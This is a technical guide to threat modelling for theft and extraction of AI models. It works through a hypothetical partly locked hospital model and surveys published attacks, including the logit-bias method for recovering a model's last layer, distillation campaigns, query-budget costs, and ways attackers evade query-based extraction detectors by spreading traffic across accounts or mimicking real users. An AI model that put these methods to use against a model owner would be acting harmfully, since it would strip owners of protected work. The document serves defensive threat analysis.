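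State intelligence services are the hardest attackers to judge from published cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed groups it tracks. It suggests this may be because attackers who once had to break into a company for its trade secrets can now try to clone some of a model's abilities through ordinary API access. But RAND warns that such groups usually go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Google may therefore have seen no attacks because there were none or because it failed to notice them.

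Stealing the files gives a thief a better result than computing the hidden weights, and leaks have happened, but the sceptics' comparison leaves out how each attack is carried out. To get the files, an outsider has to break into the owner's servers, which is a crime and may set off alarms. A customer with a partly locked model can experiment on it in private, on their own machine, for as long as the licence runs. A company that would never commit a break-in may therefore prefer to compute the hidden weights, even though that may be technically harder.

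### RAND's classes of attacker

RAND offers a widely used scale for describing how capable the attacker in a threat model is. It sorts attacks into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by the money, skill, staff and existing access behind them. Each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the classes, so a system at SL3 should stop most operations up to OC3.

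| Class | Operations | Examples of measures at the matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, a log of every sensitive access |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff can use the weights only through restricted software, limits on requests per login |
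| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| OC5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in use for customers |

Confidential computing, which appears at SL4, means running the model inside protected hardware, similar to a secure enclave. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at detailed SL5 requirements for data centres. Another RAND report applies the five classes to the theft of training know-how, which is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across documents, code and people's memories.

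The classes are most useful when an owner is deciding which attackers to leave out. Insiders first appear at OC3, so an owner who aims for SL2 implicitly accepts the risk of a dishonest employee. The distillation campaigns also exposed gaps in the levels. SL3 limits the number of requests per login, but an attacker with 24,000 accounts can stay within a generous limit on each one and still collect millions of answers.

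A more serious problem for partly open models is that RAND's scale mainly measures the ability to break in. A customer who runs the model on a hospital server or a phone may have only the skill and budget of an OC1 attacker, but already has physical access to the machine. To get that kind of access at the owner's data centre, a stranger would have to get past the guards. RAND did consider models that run on a customer's premises. For such a deployment, "secure against OC3" is incomplete until the threat model also specifies what the attacker can already touch and observe.

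The same caution applies to AI companies' promises. RAND found in 2024 that the companies' voluntary safety policies often defined their levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. An owner who relies on such a policy should check which attackers the current version excludes and whether it covers copies on customers' machines or only the company's own servers.

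### Matching attackers to kinds of theft

The evidence is strongest for attackers who train a surrogate on a model's answers. The accused companies employ expert teams, train their own large models and, if Anthropic's count is right, can collect millions of answers. An owner whose model does something commercially valuable better than any public model should plan for a competitor of this kind. There is less published evidence about small specialised models. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests that a competitor might target a custom model for financial analysis, but does not describe a case it has seen. For these models, it is more sensible to assume a rival with a few engineers and a modest budget than a campaign on MiniMax's scale.

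The people most likely to copy model files are those to whom the owner or a supplier has given some access. Recipients of LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked them, and the Mythos incidents happened through contractors. State services belong in the threat model when the weights would matter to national security, as those of Mythos might, but few owners of hospital models need to plan for them.

Published cases provide the least evidence about who would try to compute the hidden weights. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two commercial OpenAI models, so the technique works outside the laboratory. But they were researchers, and the models were hosted, not partly open. In the campaigns that Anthropic and Google describe, the attackers collected answers, and neither company reports any attempt to compute hidden layers.

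The absence of such cases from the record is weak evidence that nobody would try. Anthropic and Google found their attackers by studying requests to their own servers. When a partly locked model runs on a hospital's machines, its owner receives no such requests, so a customer could rebuild the locked layers without the owner noticing. The owner might discover the theft only when a suspiciously similar product went on sale, if at all.

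An owner therefore has to reason from motive and ability. The distillation campaigns show that some companies want selected skills from a competitor's model, have the staff to extract them and will use intermediaries to get access. Such a company could presumably also license a partly open model through an intermediary. Less skilled attackers matter once somebody has published a working attack. RAND notes that ready-made toolkits already let people with very little expertise search systems for known weaknesses. Code released with a recovery experiment could similarly let an unskilled customer who wants a few unlicensed copies carry out the attack.

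For the hospital model, the threat model could then continue like this:

> The attacker is a company that sells competing medical software. It got a licensed copy through a partner and employs engineers who can adapt published attacks. It will break its licence but will not break into the owner's servers. A second attacker is a licensed hospital that wants to run more copies than it has paid for and can use published tools without modifying them. State intelligence services are out of scope.

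## Third step: fix what the attacker can see and already knows

The competitor in the hospital threat model has a licensed copy on a machine it controls, so it can observe far more than a customer who sends questions to an API. The attacks it can carry out depend on its access level, meaning what it can observe or touch, and on what it already knows. Papers often state both assumptions in a sentence or two, and changing one of them can reverse the result. Magnitude, for instance, looked sound until researchers gave its attacker a public starting model.

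### Levels of access

| What the attacker can observe or touch | Who plausibly has this access | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers only | Any customer of a hosted model, including one who buys through a reseller | Training a surrogate on the answers |
| Top scores, for the few likeliest tokens | Developers whose API returns them | Training a surrogate on richer data; learning some facts about how the model runs |
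| Full scores, for every token | Developers who can piece them together; anyone who runs the model's last layer | Computing a hidden last layer; recognising which model produced the scores |
| Vectors passed between the hidden and public parts | A customer who runs the public part | Copying the hidden part separately from the rest |
| Disguised weights | The owner of a phone or server that stores the scrambled model | Undoing the disguise and running the model without its key |
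| Full control of the device | The same person, with administrator rights and some skill | Recording everything outside the enclave, changing the software, sending unlimited queries |
| Physical attack on the enclave | A specialist team or state service that has the machine | Reading the key or the hidden weights |
| Insider access | Staff and contractors of the owner or its suppliers | Copying the original files |

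Each row of the table, down to full control of the device, usually includes the access in the rows above it. For example, someone who can read a server's memory can also read the text and, unless the enclave withholds them, the scores. Insiders are different because they may never access the product, so locked layers do not stop them.

Attackers who see only a model's text output can still be very capable. The companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude worked from its answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the US agencies documented attackers who tried to switch routes automatically after a block and to check whether a provider had changed its model's behaviour to hinder extraction.

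Top scores also reveal small technical secrets. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) used 20 scores from a single request to identify a model's number format, and found that OpenAI had moved from 32-bit numbers in GPT-4 to a 16-bit format in GPT-4o. Knowing the format is of little use to a thief, but scores can also be a privacy problem. *What do your logits know?* (2026) used the top 20 scores to predict, better than chance, many attributes that the query had not asked about.

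The vectors passed between the hidden and public parts give an attacker much more information than output tokens do. One token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits. In a model as wide as the smallest LLaMA, the vector for each token has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at two bytes each. Much of that is redundant, but the attacker can compare the hidden part's output directly with a surrogate's instead of inferring it from the output many layers later. When the bottom few layers are locked, the customer gets these vectors by design, because the released layers can't run without them.

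### How scores exposed the last layer of commercial models

The attack by Carlini and colleagues on OpenAI's models depends on a regularity in the scores, which is easiest to see in a tiny model. Suppose the model's top layer outputs two numbers, a and b, and its vocabulary has three tokens. The last table of weights, W, might give the first token a score of a, the second b and the third a + b. The third score is then the sum of the first two for every prompt, so every list of three scores lies on the same flat plane. The plane has two dimensions because the top layer outputs two numbers.

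In a model of any size, the number of dimensions equals the hidden width, which is how many numbers the top layer outputs. The attacker finds it by collecting scores for one prompt after another until each new list is a combination of earlier ones. In the tiny model, two prompts might give the scores (2, 1, 3) and (0, 3, 3). A third gives (4, −1, 3), which is twice the first list minus the second, so the attacker counts two dimensions.

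Rounding errors make the count slightly inexact. Carlini and colleagues found 2,047 directions for Pythia-1.4B, a public model with a width of 2,048. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, they found 757 because the model barely uses the other 11 directions.

No commercial API they knew of returned the score of every token. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the top five and let users add a bias to chosen tokens. The researchers gave four tokens a bias B large enough to lift them into the top five beside the model's natural favourite, R. If z is a token's original logit and y the log-probability that comes back, then

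z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

for each of the four tokens i. The softmax shifts all the log-probabilities by the same amount, so the shift cancels. Each request reveals four more scores relative to R's, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 requests per prompt in this simple version.

Finding the width cost $1 for ada and $2 for babbage, and computing the whole last layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5, the researchers found only the width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that the full layer would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI had given permission for the experiment and confirmed the widths. The recovered weights matched the originals almost exactly after the researchers allowed for an unknown change of coordinates. Queries cannot reveal which coordinates the model uses, because the owner could transform W and undo the transformation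 in the earlier layers without changing any scores.

The stolen layer is a small part of the model. In LLaMA 65B, the largest LLaMA-type model that Carlini and colleagues tested, W has 8,192 × 32,000 entries. That is about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. In the 7-billion-weight version, the share is just under 2%. A rival can't sell this layer because it can't produce answers on its own. Carlini and colleagues think the attack probably can't be extended to a second layer, because a single non-linear step invalidates the argument behind it.

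They notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited how users could combine log-probabilities with a bias in the same request. The attack remained possible because an attacker can still find each score by trial and error using the bias alone, but the best method of this kind needed 3.7 queries per score, up from 0.25. Anthropic had never offered the bias setting, so its models were not vulnerable.

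Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and counted between 4,600 and 4,650 directions. They thought the true width was probably 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted answers would inflate the count. Carlini and colleagues had the exact figure but withheld it at OpenAI's request.

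Finlayson and colleagues were much less worried about their finding. They point out that the directions a model's scores can take act as a signature, which customers can use to check what a provider is running. If the scores change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned only part of the model. They concluded that these benefits outweigh the harm, since knowing the model's width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model. They wrote that removing the bias setting would stop the attack, but customers use it to block unwanted words. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin also wants providers to return scores, especially for open-weight models and those behind the frontier, where model theft isn't a threat.

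Chauvin's exception makes sense if the whole model is public, but it is risky if the provider has added a private layer to a public model, because an attacker may then need only scores to compute that layer.

### A public encoder with a private last layer

Developers can build a text classifier cheaply by taking a public encoder, a network that turns a passage into a list of numbers, and training a small private layer that turns the list into an answer. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on classifiers of this kind. One of the encoders was BERT-base, which turns each passage x into a list of 768 numbers, g(x). The private layer scores the possible answers by computing A · g(x) + b, where A and b are secret.

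Suppose the owner freezes the encoder, which means leaving its public weights unchanged while training the private layer. The attacker can then run the encoder at home and knows g(x) for every passage sent to the API. For a classifier with two answers, subtracting one returned log-probability from the other cancels the softmax's constant and leaves

log P(positive) − log P(negative) = a · g(x) + c

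where a is a list of 768 unknown weights and c is one more unknown. This is the equation that Tramèr and colleagues solved for logistic regression, with the encoder's output in place of the raw input. Each passage gives one equation, so 769 passages are enough. A task with three answers has twice as many unknowns, but each query gives two equations. Rounding errors make some extra queries worthwhile.

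The passages can be quite ordinary, as long as their lists of numbers point in enough different directions. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used sentences from the tasks' own test sets, so a provider watching for strange inputs would have seen nothing unusual. They ran the attack on a sentiment task with two answers and on a task with three, in which the classifier judges how two sentences are logically related. These are the results for BERT-base:

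| Task | Encoder | Queries | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Frozen | 769 | 75% | 100% |
| Sentiment | Fine-tuned | 1,821 | 91% | 83% |
| Sentence relations | Frozen | 1,536 | 43% | 100% |
| Sentence relations | Fine-tuned | 3,456 | 83% | 44% |

The perfectly copied classifiers were poor. On sentence relations, the target's accuracy was 43%, against 33% for guessing, so it was hardly worth stealing. Fine-tuning the encoder along with the private layer made the target far more accurate. It also made the attacker's equations wrong, because the private layer no longer received the g(x) that the public encoder computes. On this task, the owner had a good reason to fine-tune even if theft were not a concern. The attack is more dangerous where a frozen encoder already works well.

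Fine-tuning does not protect the classifier from distillation. With 39,270 queries, a surrogate that started from public BERT-base and trained on the target's probabilities reached 75% fidelity on sentence relations. A hybrid attack distils the whole model first, then uses the improved encoder to solve for the last layer without extra queries. This raised fidelity in 15 of 18 combinations of model and task, but only by a few points, and slightly lowered it for BERT-base on sentence relations, so most of the fidelity came from distillation.

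A recent experiment appears to show that a frozen public encoder makes theft harder. The target model in *Gecko* (2026) combines a public image encoder with a private layer and is 95.48% accurate. The attacker distilled it with 6,400 queries. A surrogate that trained all its weights reached 85.71%, while one that kept the exact public encoder and trained only the last layer reached 55.81%.

But the target consists of that encoder and one private layer, so a surrogate built the same way could in principle reach 95.48%. The low score of 55.81% reflects the training method and the attacker's queries, which came from a different image collection. If the private layer is linear and the API returns precise probabilities, as in this experiment, an attacker could try solving for the layer instead. The low score should reassure an owner only if that attack fails.

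### What the attacker knows beforehand

An attacker needs some knowledge of the architecture to know which equations to solve for the weights. A company can rarely count on keeping the architecture of a partly open model secret, because the released layers reveal most of it and a public base model comes with a full description. If the company doesn't name its base model but leaves the last table of weights unchanged, anyone who can reconstruct full scores may be able to identify the base by comparing the scores' signature with those of public models. Finlayson and colleagues note that slight fine-tuning would defeat this test.

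Attackers can also use fingerprinting to identify the model they are attacking. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) includes such attacks on language models that run on users' devices. Some researchers now drop the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does so for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

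It is harder to generalise about how much an attacker gains from data similar to the target's training data. With 1,536 queries against the fine-tuned sentiment classifier, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' algebraic attack reached 81% fidelity using real sentences from the task and 63% using nonsense strings. However, *Thieves of Sesame Street* found that random sequences of words were effective for distillation, even on complex tasks such as answering questions, with a budget of less than $400. In that paper, the attacker and the target both started from public models such as BERT. Such a model has already learned a good deal about language, which partly makes up for unsuitable queries.

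This complicates Shafran and colleagues' finding that suitable data matters more than clever queries. The owner of the hospital model doesn't need to settle which matters more, because a licensed hospital has its own clinical notes, the kind of text the model was made for. The competing software company may have access to similar notes through its partner. Assuming that either has only random text would overstate the protection.

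A public starting model helps an attacker most when the owner has changed it little. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that the fidelity of the algebraic attack fell from 100% as they fine-tuned the encoder more strongly. Cursor changed all of Kimi K2.5's weights, so an attacker can't treat most of Cursor's model as known and solve for the rest. The attacker can still start distillation from Kimi K2.5.

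The threat model should normally also assume an adaptive attacker, because researchers publish the designs of their protections and a customer can study the released software throughout the licence period.

### When users can see more than the owner intended

A product's documentation describes the access its owner meant to give, but actual access can differ considerably, as OpenAI's reasoning models show. These models work through a problem in a long internal text before they answer, and OpenAI gives API users at most a summary of that text. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls such reasoning a prime target because it records how a model arrives at its answer.

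In October 2026 the security firm Xint disclosed that it had obtained the raw reasoning anyway, through a feature for handling long conversations. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Xint found the flaw in August and OpenAI fixed it on October 23. OpenAI had already tightened its protections in August, after other researchers exposed hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but those changes did not cover this feature. Xint did not report training a model on what it recovered, so its disclosure does not show how much a thief would gain from the reasoning.

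Real attackers were after the same material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who had been extracting protected reasoning since at least early July 2026. They did it by manipulating their interactions with the models, which any customer can attempt, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. A threat model written that summer would have been wrong to assume that users see only answers and summaries, even though that assumption matched OpenAI's documentation.

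The extra access was probably valuable. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and that those that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. O'Shei also reports that in an internal test, extraction attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a large improvement against the methods tested, but the test can't measure protection against methods nobody has thought of yet. O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning because customers need it to notice when an autonomous system is going wrong.

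For a partly open model, unintended access could come from a debugging mode that prints confidence scores or a crash report that saves part of the memory. An owner should therefore have someone try to extract more from the finished product than the design allows, and base the threat model on what that person finds.

### Writing down the reasons

Every assumption about access or knowledge needs a reason that a colleague could check, and a note of what would make it false. For the hospital model, with its locked bottom layers, the record might look like this:

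| Assumption | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sees the vectors leaving the locked layers and the scores for every token | The released layers run on the customer's machine and need the vectors to work | A redesign that moves the boundary |
| The attacker knows the architecture and the public base model | The released layers and the documentation reveal them | Nothing likely |
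| The attacker has clinical text similar to the training data | Licensed hospitals keep such notes | A leak of the training data itself, which would make the attacker stronger |
| The attacker cannot read the locked layers inside the enclave | The maker's security documentation and an outside test of this machine | A new attack on this type of enclave, or an update that alters it |
| The attacker has no help from the owner's staff | Few employees can reach the weights, and the owner logs each access | A new supplier, or an unexplained entry in the log |

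The first three rows list what the owner assumes the attacker has, and the last two list what the owner assumes the attacker lacks. The last two need stronger evidence, because if the owner is wrong, the protection may fail without anyone noticing. Overestimating the attacker usually just means paying for stronger protection than necessary. The owner still can't assume the attacker has everything, since no choice of locked layers would protect the model from an attacker who can read the enclave.

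That row deserves the most scrutiny in this case. The competitor, as described earlier, would break its licence but would not break into the owner's servers. Opening up a machine on its partner's premises only breaches the licence, so the competitor's scruples do not rule out a physical attack. The owner can exclude one only if it is too difficult or too expensive for this competitor, and the record should include who made that judgement and the date.

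## Fourth step: set the query budget and price it

The query budget is the largest number of inputs the attacker can send to the target model. The hospital threat model now lists what the competitor can see, but it doesn't yet set this limit. An engineer with a licensed copy could send it a thousand clinical notes or a hundred million, and a protection that works against the smaller number may fail against the larger one.

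### Stealing a model within q queries

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, define the budget through an experiment. The attacker knows what type of model the target is, sends it at most q inputs, sees the answers and then produces a surrogate M_S. A function Err, fixed in advance, measures how far the surrogate is from the target. The attack succeeds if

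Pr[Err(M_S) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the error the attacker can tolerate and δ is the chance that the attack fails. The probability covers the attacker's own random choices, and the condition has to hold for every target of that type. For the hospital model, Err could be the number of points by which the surrogate falls short of the target's 70, with ε set to three. If δ is 0.1, the attack has to produce a surrogate that scores at least 67 in nine runs out of ten.

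Researchers who want to show that an attack works choose a small δ. An owner should worry even at a much larger δ. An attack that succeeds in one run out of ten is already dangerous, because ten independent runs would give the attacker a 65% chance of at least one good surrogate.

The smallest q that satisfies the condition is the attack's query complexity. The budget is the number of queries the attacker can make, and a protection holds only while the best available attack needs more than that. Query complexity varies widely with the target. For the logistic regression described earlier, one query per unknown weight is enough.

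The number of queries needed also depends on how the attacker chooses them. For example, a model might return "no" below a secret threshold between 0 and 1 and "yes" above it. An attacker who sends random numbers needs on the order of 1/ε queries to find the threshold to within ε. One who always queries the midpoint of the remaining interval needs about log₂(1/ε), which is ten queries for an accuracy of one thousandth. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used similar methods on classifiers that divide their inputs with a single flat boundary. Copying most of them took 900 queries, which cost $0.09 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction. If the service gave random answers some of the time, the cost rose about fortyfold, to $3.65.

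### Why a bare count misleads

A query to a ten-class image classifier returns one label, which carries at most 3.3 bits. A query to a language model may return a word or several pages. When a model's bottom layers are locked, a customer who feeds in a 500-token clinical note gets 500 vectors, each with thousands of numbers. "Ten thousand queries" could mean any of these, so a threat model should also record how long the queries are and what each one returns.

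Published query counts are also not minimums, since a later attack may need far fewer. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, copied a CIFAR10 classifier from its labels alone, without any of its training data, using about 8 million queries. An earlier attack under the same conditions had used 4 billion. An owner who relied on the older figure and considered a billion queries harmless would have allowed over 100 times as many as the newer attack used. Sanyal and colleagues chose the 8 million limit themselves, so it is not a minimum either.

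The same number of queries can also help one surrogate more than another, so a budget that looks harmless when the surrogate already has a skill may be quite dangerous when it has to learn that skill. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, trained small language models on the kind of question-and-answer pairs an attacker would collect, then tested them on school mathematics problems. A model with half a billion weights gained 9.8 points from 100 pairs and nothing more from 900, because it could already do the mathematics and had only learned the expected answer format. A weaker model started at 3.5% and gained 7.5 points from 1,000 pairs, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000.

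### When it is cheaper to buy labels

Shafran and colleagues found through controlled comparisons that suitable data matters more than clever queries. An attack's result depends on the data the attacker already holds, any unrelated data they add and their strategy for choosing queries. Shafran and colleagues point out that published attacks varied all three at once, so nobody could tell whether a good result came from the strategy or the data.

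The first attacker tested had no strategy and sent a random sample of the target's own training inputs. The targets were a CIFAR10 image classifier and a text classifier for sentence relations.

| Share of the training data the attacker holds | Surrogate's accuracy, images | Surrogate's accuracy, sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Target, for comparison | 95.54% | 83.64% |

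The attacker could then add unrelated queries, such as photographs from another collection or synthetic images. With these queries, an attacker targeting an image model improved by up to 50% when holding 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% when holding half of it.

To find out why unrelated queries helped, the researchers altered the target. When the target was unsure about an input, which usually meant the input was unlike its training data, a substitute returned a false label. The substitute gave similar inputs the same false label, so the attacker could not easily spot the deception. The unrelated queries lost much of their value, and some attackers did worse than if they had sent none. The effect was weaker for text, where Wikipedia sentences and strings of random words were close enough to the real task to get genuine answers.

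In the last comparison, surrogates trained on the target's confidence scores, on its labels alone, and on the true labels were almost equally accurate. The attacker was in effect using the target as a labelling service and could have hired another one instead.

Shafran and colleagues worked out what that implies for CIFAR10. Amazon would have charged $0.04 an image to label all 60,000, or $2,400. If p is the price of a query, an attack that uses 20 million synthetic images pays only if

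20,000,000 × p < $2,400, so p < $0.00012

and an attack that uses 3,000 well-chosen images pays if

3,000 × p < $2,400, so p < $0.80

In 2019 Microsoft charged $0.0005 per prediction, according to Chandrasekaran and colleagues. At that price the synthetic attack would have cost $10,000, over four times as much as honest labelling.

The $0.80 figure overstates the attacker's gain. Three thousand images are 5% of the collection, and even 10% of the training data produced a surrogate 16 points worse than the target. An attacker who already has those 3,000 images could pay Amazon $120 to label them, and Shafran and colleagues' results suggest that the labels would work just as well. A query to this target is therefore worth about four cents, leaving out the cost of training.

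The experiments covered only image and text classifiers, but the finding about data partly carries over to language models. When Khilar replaced half of an attacker's mathematics queries with ordinary chat requests, the weaker surrogate lost between a quarter and a half of its gain, because the chat requests taught it no mathematics. But suitable queries are easy to find for a common skill such as mathematics, since large collections of problems are public.

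The finding about labels is mostly reversed for language models, because querying the model usually costs less than paying a person. Having someone label a picture as a cat costs four cents, but writing several hundred words of sound clinical reasoning takes a specialist's time. A hosted language model writes that much for a cent or two. Shafran and colleagues make an exception for medical data, where even simple labels are expensive, so their result gives the owner of the hospital model little reassurance.

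### What 10,000 answers added

Liu and colleagues published the most systematic comparison of budgets for language models in October 2026. They ran six attacks on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, using a Llama model with eight billion as the starting point for every surrogate. The attacker saw only text. Most of the queries were ordinary user requests, and the rest came from public collections of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The researchers ran four of the attacks at three budgets:

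- SeqKD trains the surrogate directly on the target's answers.
- SODA continues from SeqKD's surrogate and trains it to prefer the target's answers to its own.
- Model Leeching puts the queries into templates and keeps only the final answer from each reply.
- QEDKS starts from a few seed questions and generates more, including follow-ups to earlier answers.

Accuracy is the average over six tests. Similarity is the BERTScore between the surrogate's replies and the target's, where higher means closer.

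| Attack | Accuracy: 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Similarity: 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

Using a hundred times as many queries raised SODA's accuracy by about half a point and lowered accuracy for the other three attacks. At 1,000 queries, SODA had the highest average accuracy and QEDKS had the highest similarity. GAD, one of the two attacks tested only at that budget, scored highest on mathematics but lowest on average.

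A thief with test data can keep an earlier surrogate, so the falling scores do not protect the model.

The benchmark omits both the starting model's score and the target's, so we can't be certain whether the attacks helped at all. With 100 queries, SeqKD updates the surrogate's weights only three or four times, so its 60.70% is probably close to the untouched model's score. If so, nearly all the accuracy in the table was there before the attack, which would fit Khilar's result for the model that already had the skill. The table does show that 9,900 further answers added almost nothing on these six general tests. It doesn't measure what the same answers would add on a specialised skill that the public model lacks.

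Liu and colleagues give one before-and-after comparison, for a different pair of models. They put 508 multiple-choice questions to the target, a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, and to several smaller models. Before extraction, the starting model, with seven billion weights, chose the same answer as the target 27.8% of the time. After extraction with 1,000 queries, agreement was 25.2% for SeqKD, 25.4% for SODA and 46.7% for QEDKS. But a real attacker would have started from Qwen's own instruction-trained version of the small model, which anyone can download and which agreed with the target 70.5% of the time without any extraction.

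The benchmark also tested ten defences on the Qwen models. Three of them alter the target's answers to make them poor training material. The largest drop in a surrogate's accuracy was 3.5 points, for one defence against QEDKS, and the same defence slightly improved SODA's surrogate. Three others plant a statistical signal in the answers that the owner can later look for in a suspected copy, but surrogates often failed to learn it. A seventh defence, which tries to recognise copies by their answers to test questions, did worse than guessing. The remaining three monitor the queries and matter most for the budget because they could cut an attack short.

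### Converting queries into money and time

The price of an attack through an API is

cost = q × (t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out)

where t_in and t_out are the numbers of tokens in an average query and its answer, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at roughly three-quarters of an English word. Suppose each query has 300 tokens and each answer 700, or about 525 words. At the prices that Anthropic and OpenAI's *Pricing* listed in autumn 2026, the costs would be as follows. Sixteen million is roughly the total that Anthropic counted across the three distillation campaigns.

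| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | 10,000 queries | 1 million | 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $9 | $900 | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $152 | $15,200 | $243,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $380 | $38,000 | $608,000 |

Both companies halve these prices for large jobs that can wait, but reasoning tokens and failed requests that have to be repeated add to the cost. *DuoCook* (2026), a benchmark in which models play a cooking game, includes both in its costs and counts reasoning tokens as output. If Opus 5.5 wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, a query would cost 11.5 cents instead of 1.5. An attacker who buys through resellers also can't assume the official price. *DuoCook* found that list prices underestimated the bill for a model it reached through an intermediary, which may have passed requests to more expensive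 providers.

Companies can usually afford an extraction attack. One that uses a million queries to Opus 5.5 costs less than many firms pay an engineer for a few months. The price does deter hobbyists, and it rules out methods that need billions of queries.

Accounts limit how fast the attacker can go:

days = q / (number of accounts × queries per account per day)

A million queries at 500 a day would take one account five and a half years, but 100 accounts could finish in 20 days. The right daily figure depends on how cautious the attacker is. Khilar cites two campaigns that Anthropic reported in September 2026. One sent several hundred requests per account per day, and the other passed on real customers' requests at about six per account per day. At six a day, a million queries in 20 days would take more than 8,000 accounts.

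### How far detection can shorten an API budget

A query detector looks for traffic that differs from ordinary use. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turn each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare a batch of new queries with past ones:

D = S(new, new) + S(past, past) − 2 × S(new, past)

Here S is the average similarity between pairs of queries drawn from the two groups. If the new batch resembles past traffic, the terms cancel and D is near zero. The detector raises an alarm when D exceeds 95% of the values obtained by comparing past batches with each other.

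In batches of 1,500 queries, this detector caught every batch that came entirely from an attacker, with false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary batches. When the attacker sent only 5% of the queries in a batch, it caught 59% of the batches. PRADA, an older detector, caught 77.8% of the batches that came entirely from an attacker and gave false alarms on 7.3% of ordinary ones.

The October benchmark by Liu and colleagues tested the same detector on batches of 50 queries. It flagged every batch from QEDKS, whose templates and follow-up questions form an unusual pattern, and none from SeqKD, whose queries were mostly ordinary user requests. The false-alarm rates are very rough because they came from only four ordinary batches. An attacker who takes queries from a collection of real questions may escape a detector that performs very well against generated ones.

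Khilar studied an attacker who spreads the work over 50 accounts, each as active as a typical user. The traffic came from a public log of real chatbot conversations. Khilar fixed the design of three detectors, then tested them on 17 weeks of traffic that hadn't been used in the design. They caught campaigns based on a mathematics dataset in 86% to 100% of weeks. In earlier tests, detectors that judged each account separately had caught almost none. When the attacker replaced half the queries with ordinary ones, two of the three detectors failed completely. The third, which checks whether accounts depart from normal traffic in the same direction, however slightly, still caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks.

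Detection limits the query budget but does not reduce it to zero, because the attacker keeps the answers already received. At 1,640 queries a week, an attacker caught at the end of the first week had collected enough to raise the weaker surrogate's score by 8.8 points, more than half of its gain from 10,000 queries. Attackers could avoid all three detectors by sending queries that closely resembled real users' requests, but the best of these campaigns gained only 42% as much as the easily detected one.

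These results probably overstate what a large provider could achieve. In them, the attacker's accounts made up at least 14% of those monitored. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both reliable and sensitive. The best detector's success also fell from 98% to 32% when the attacker increased the campaign slowly while the detector was still learning what normal traffic looks like. A customer who runs a benchmark from several accounts can look exactly like a thief, and if an attacker passes on real users' requests, the queries may contain nothing to detect.

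### The budget of someone who owns the machine

These limits don't apply to a customer who runs the model on their own machine. At five queries a second, the machine handles 432,000 a day. Ten thousand queries take 33 minutes, and a million take a little over two days. The customer pays for electricity and machine time but not per query, needs no extra accounts, and sends the owner no traffic to monitor.

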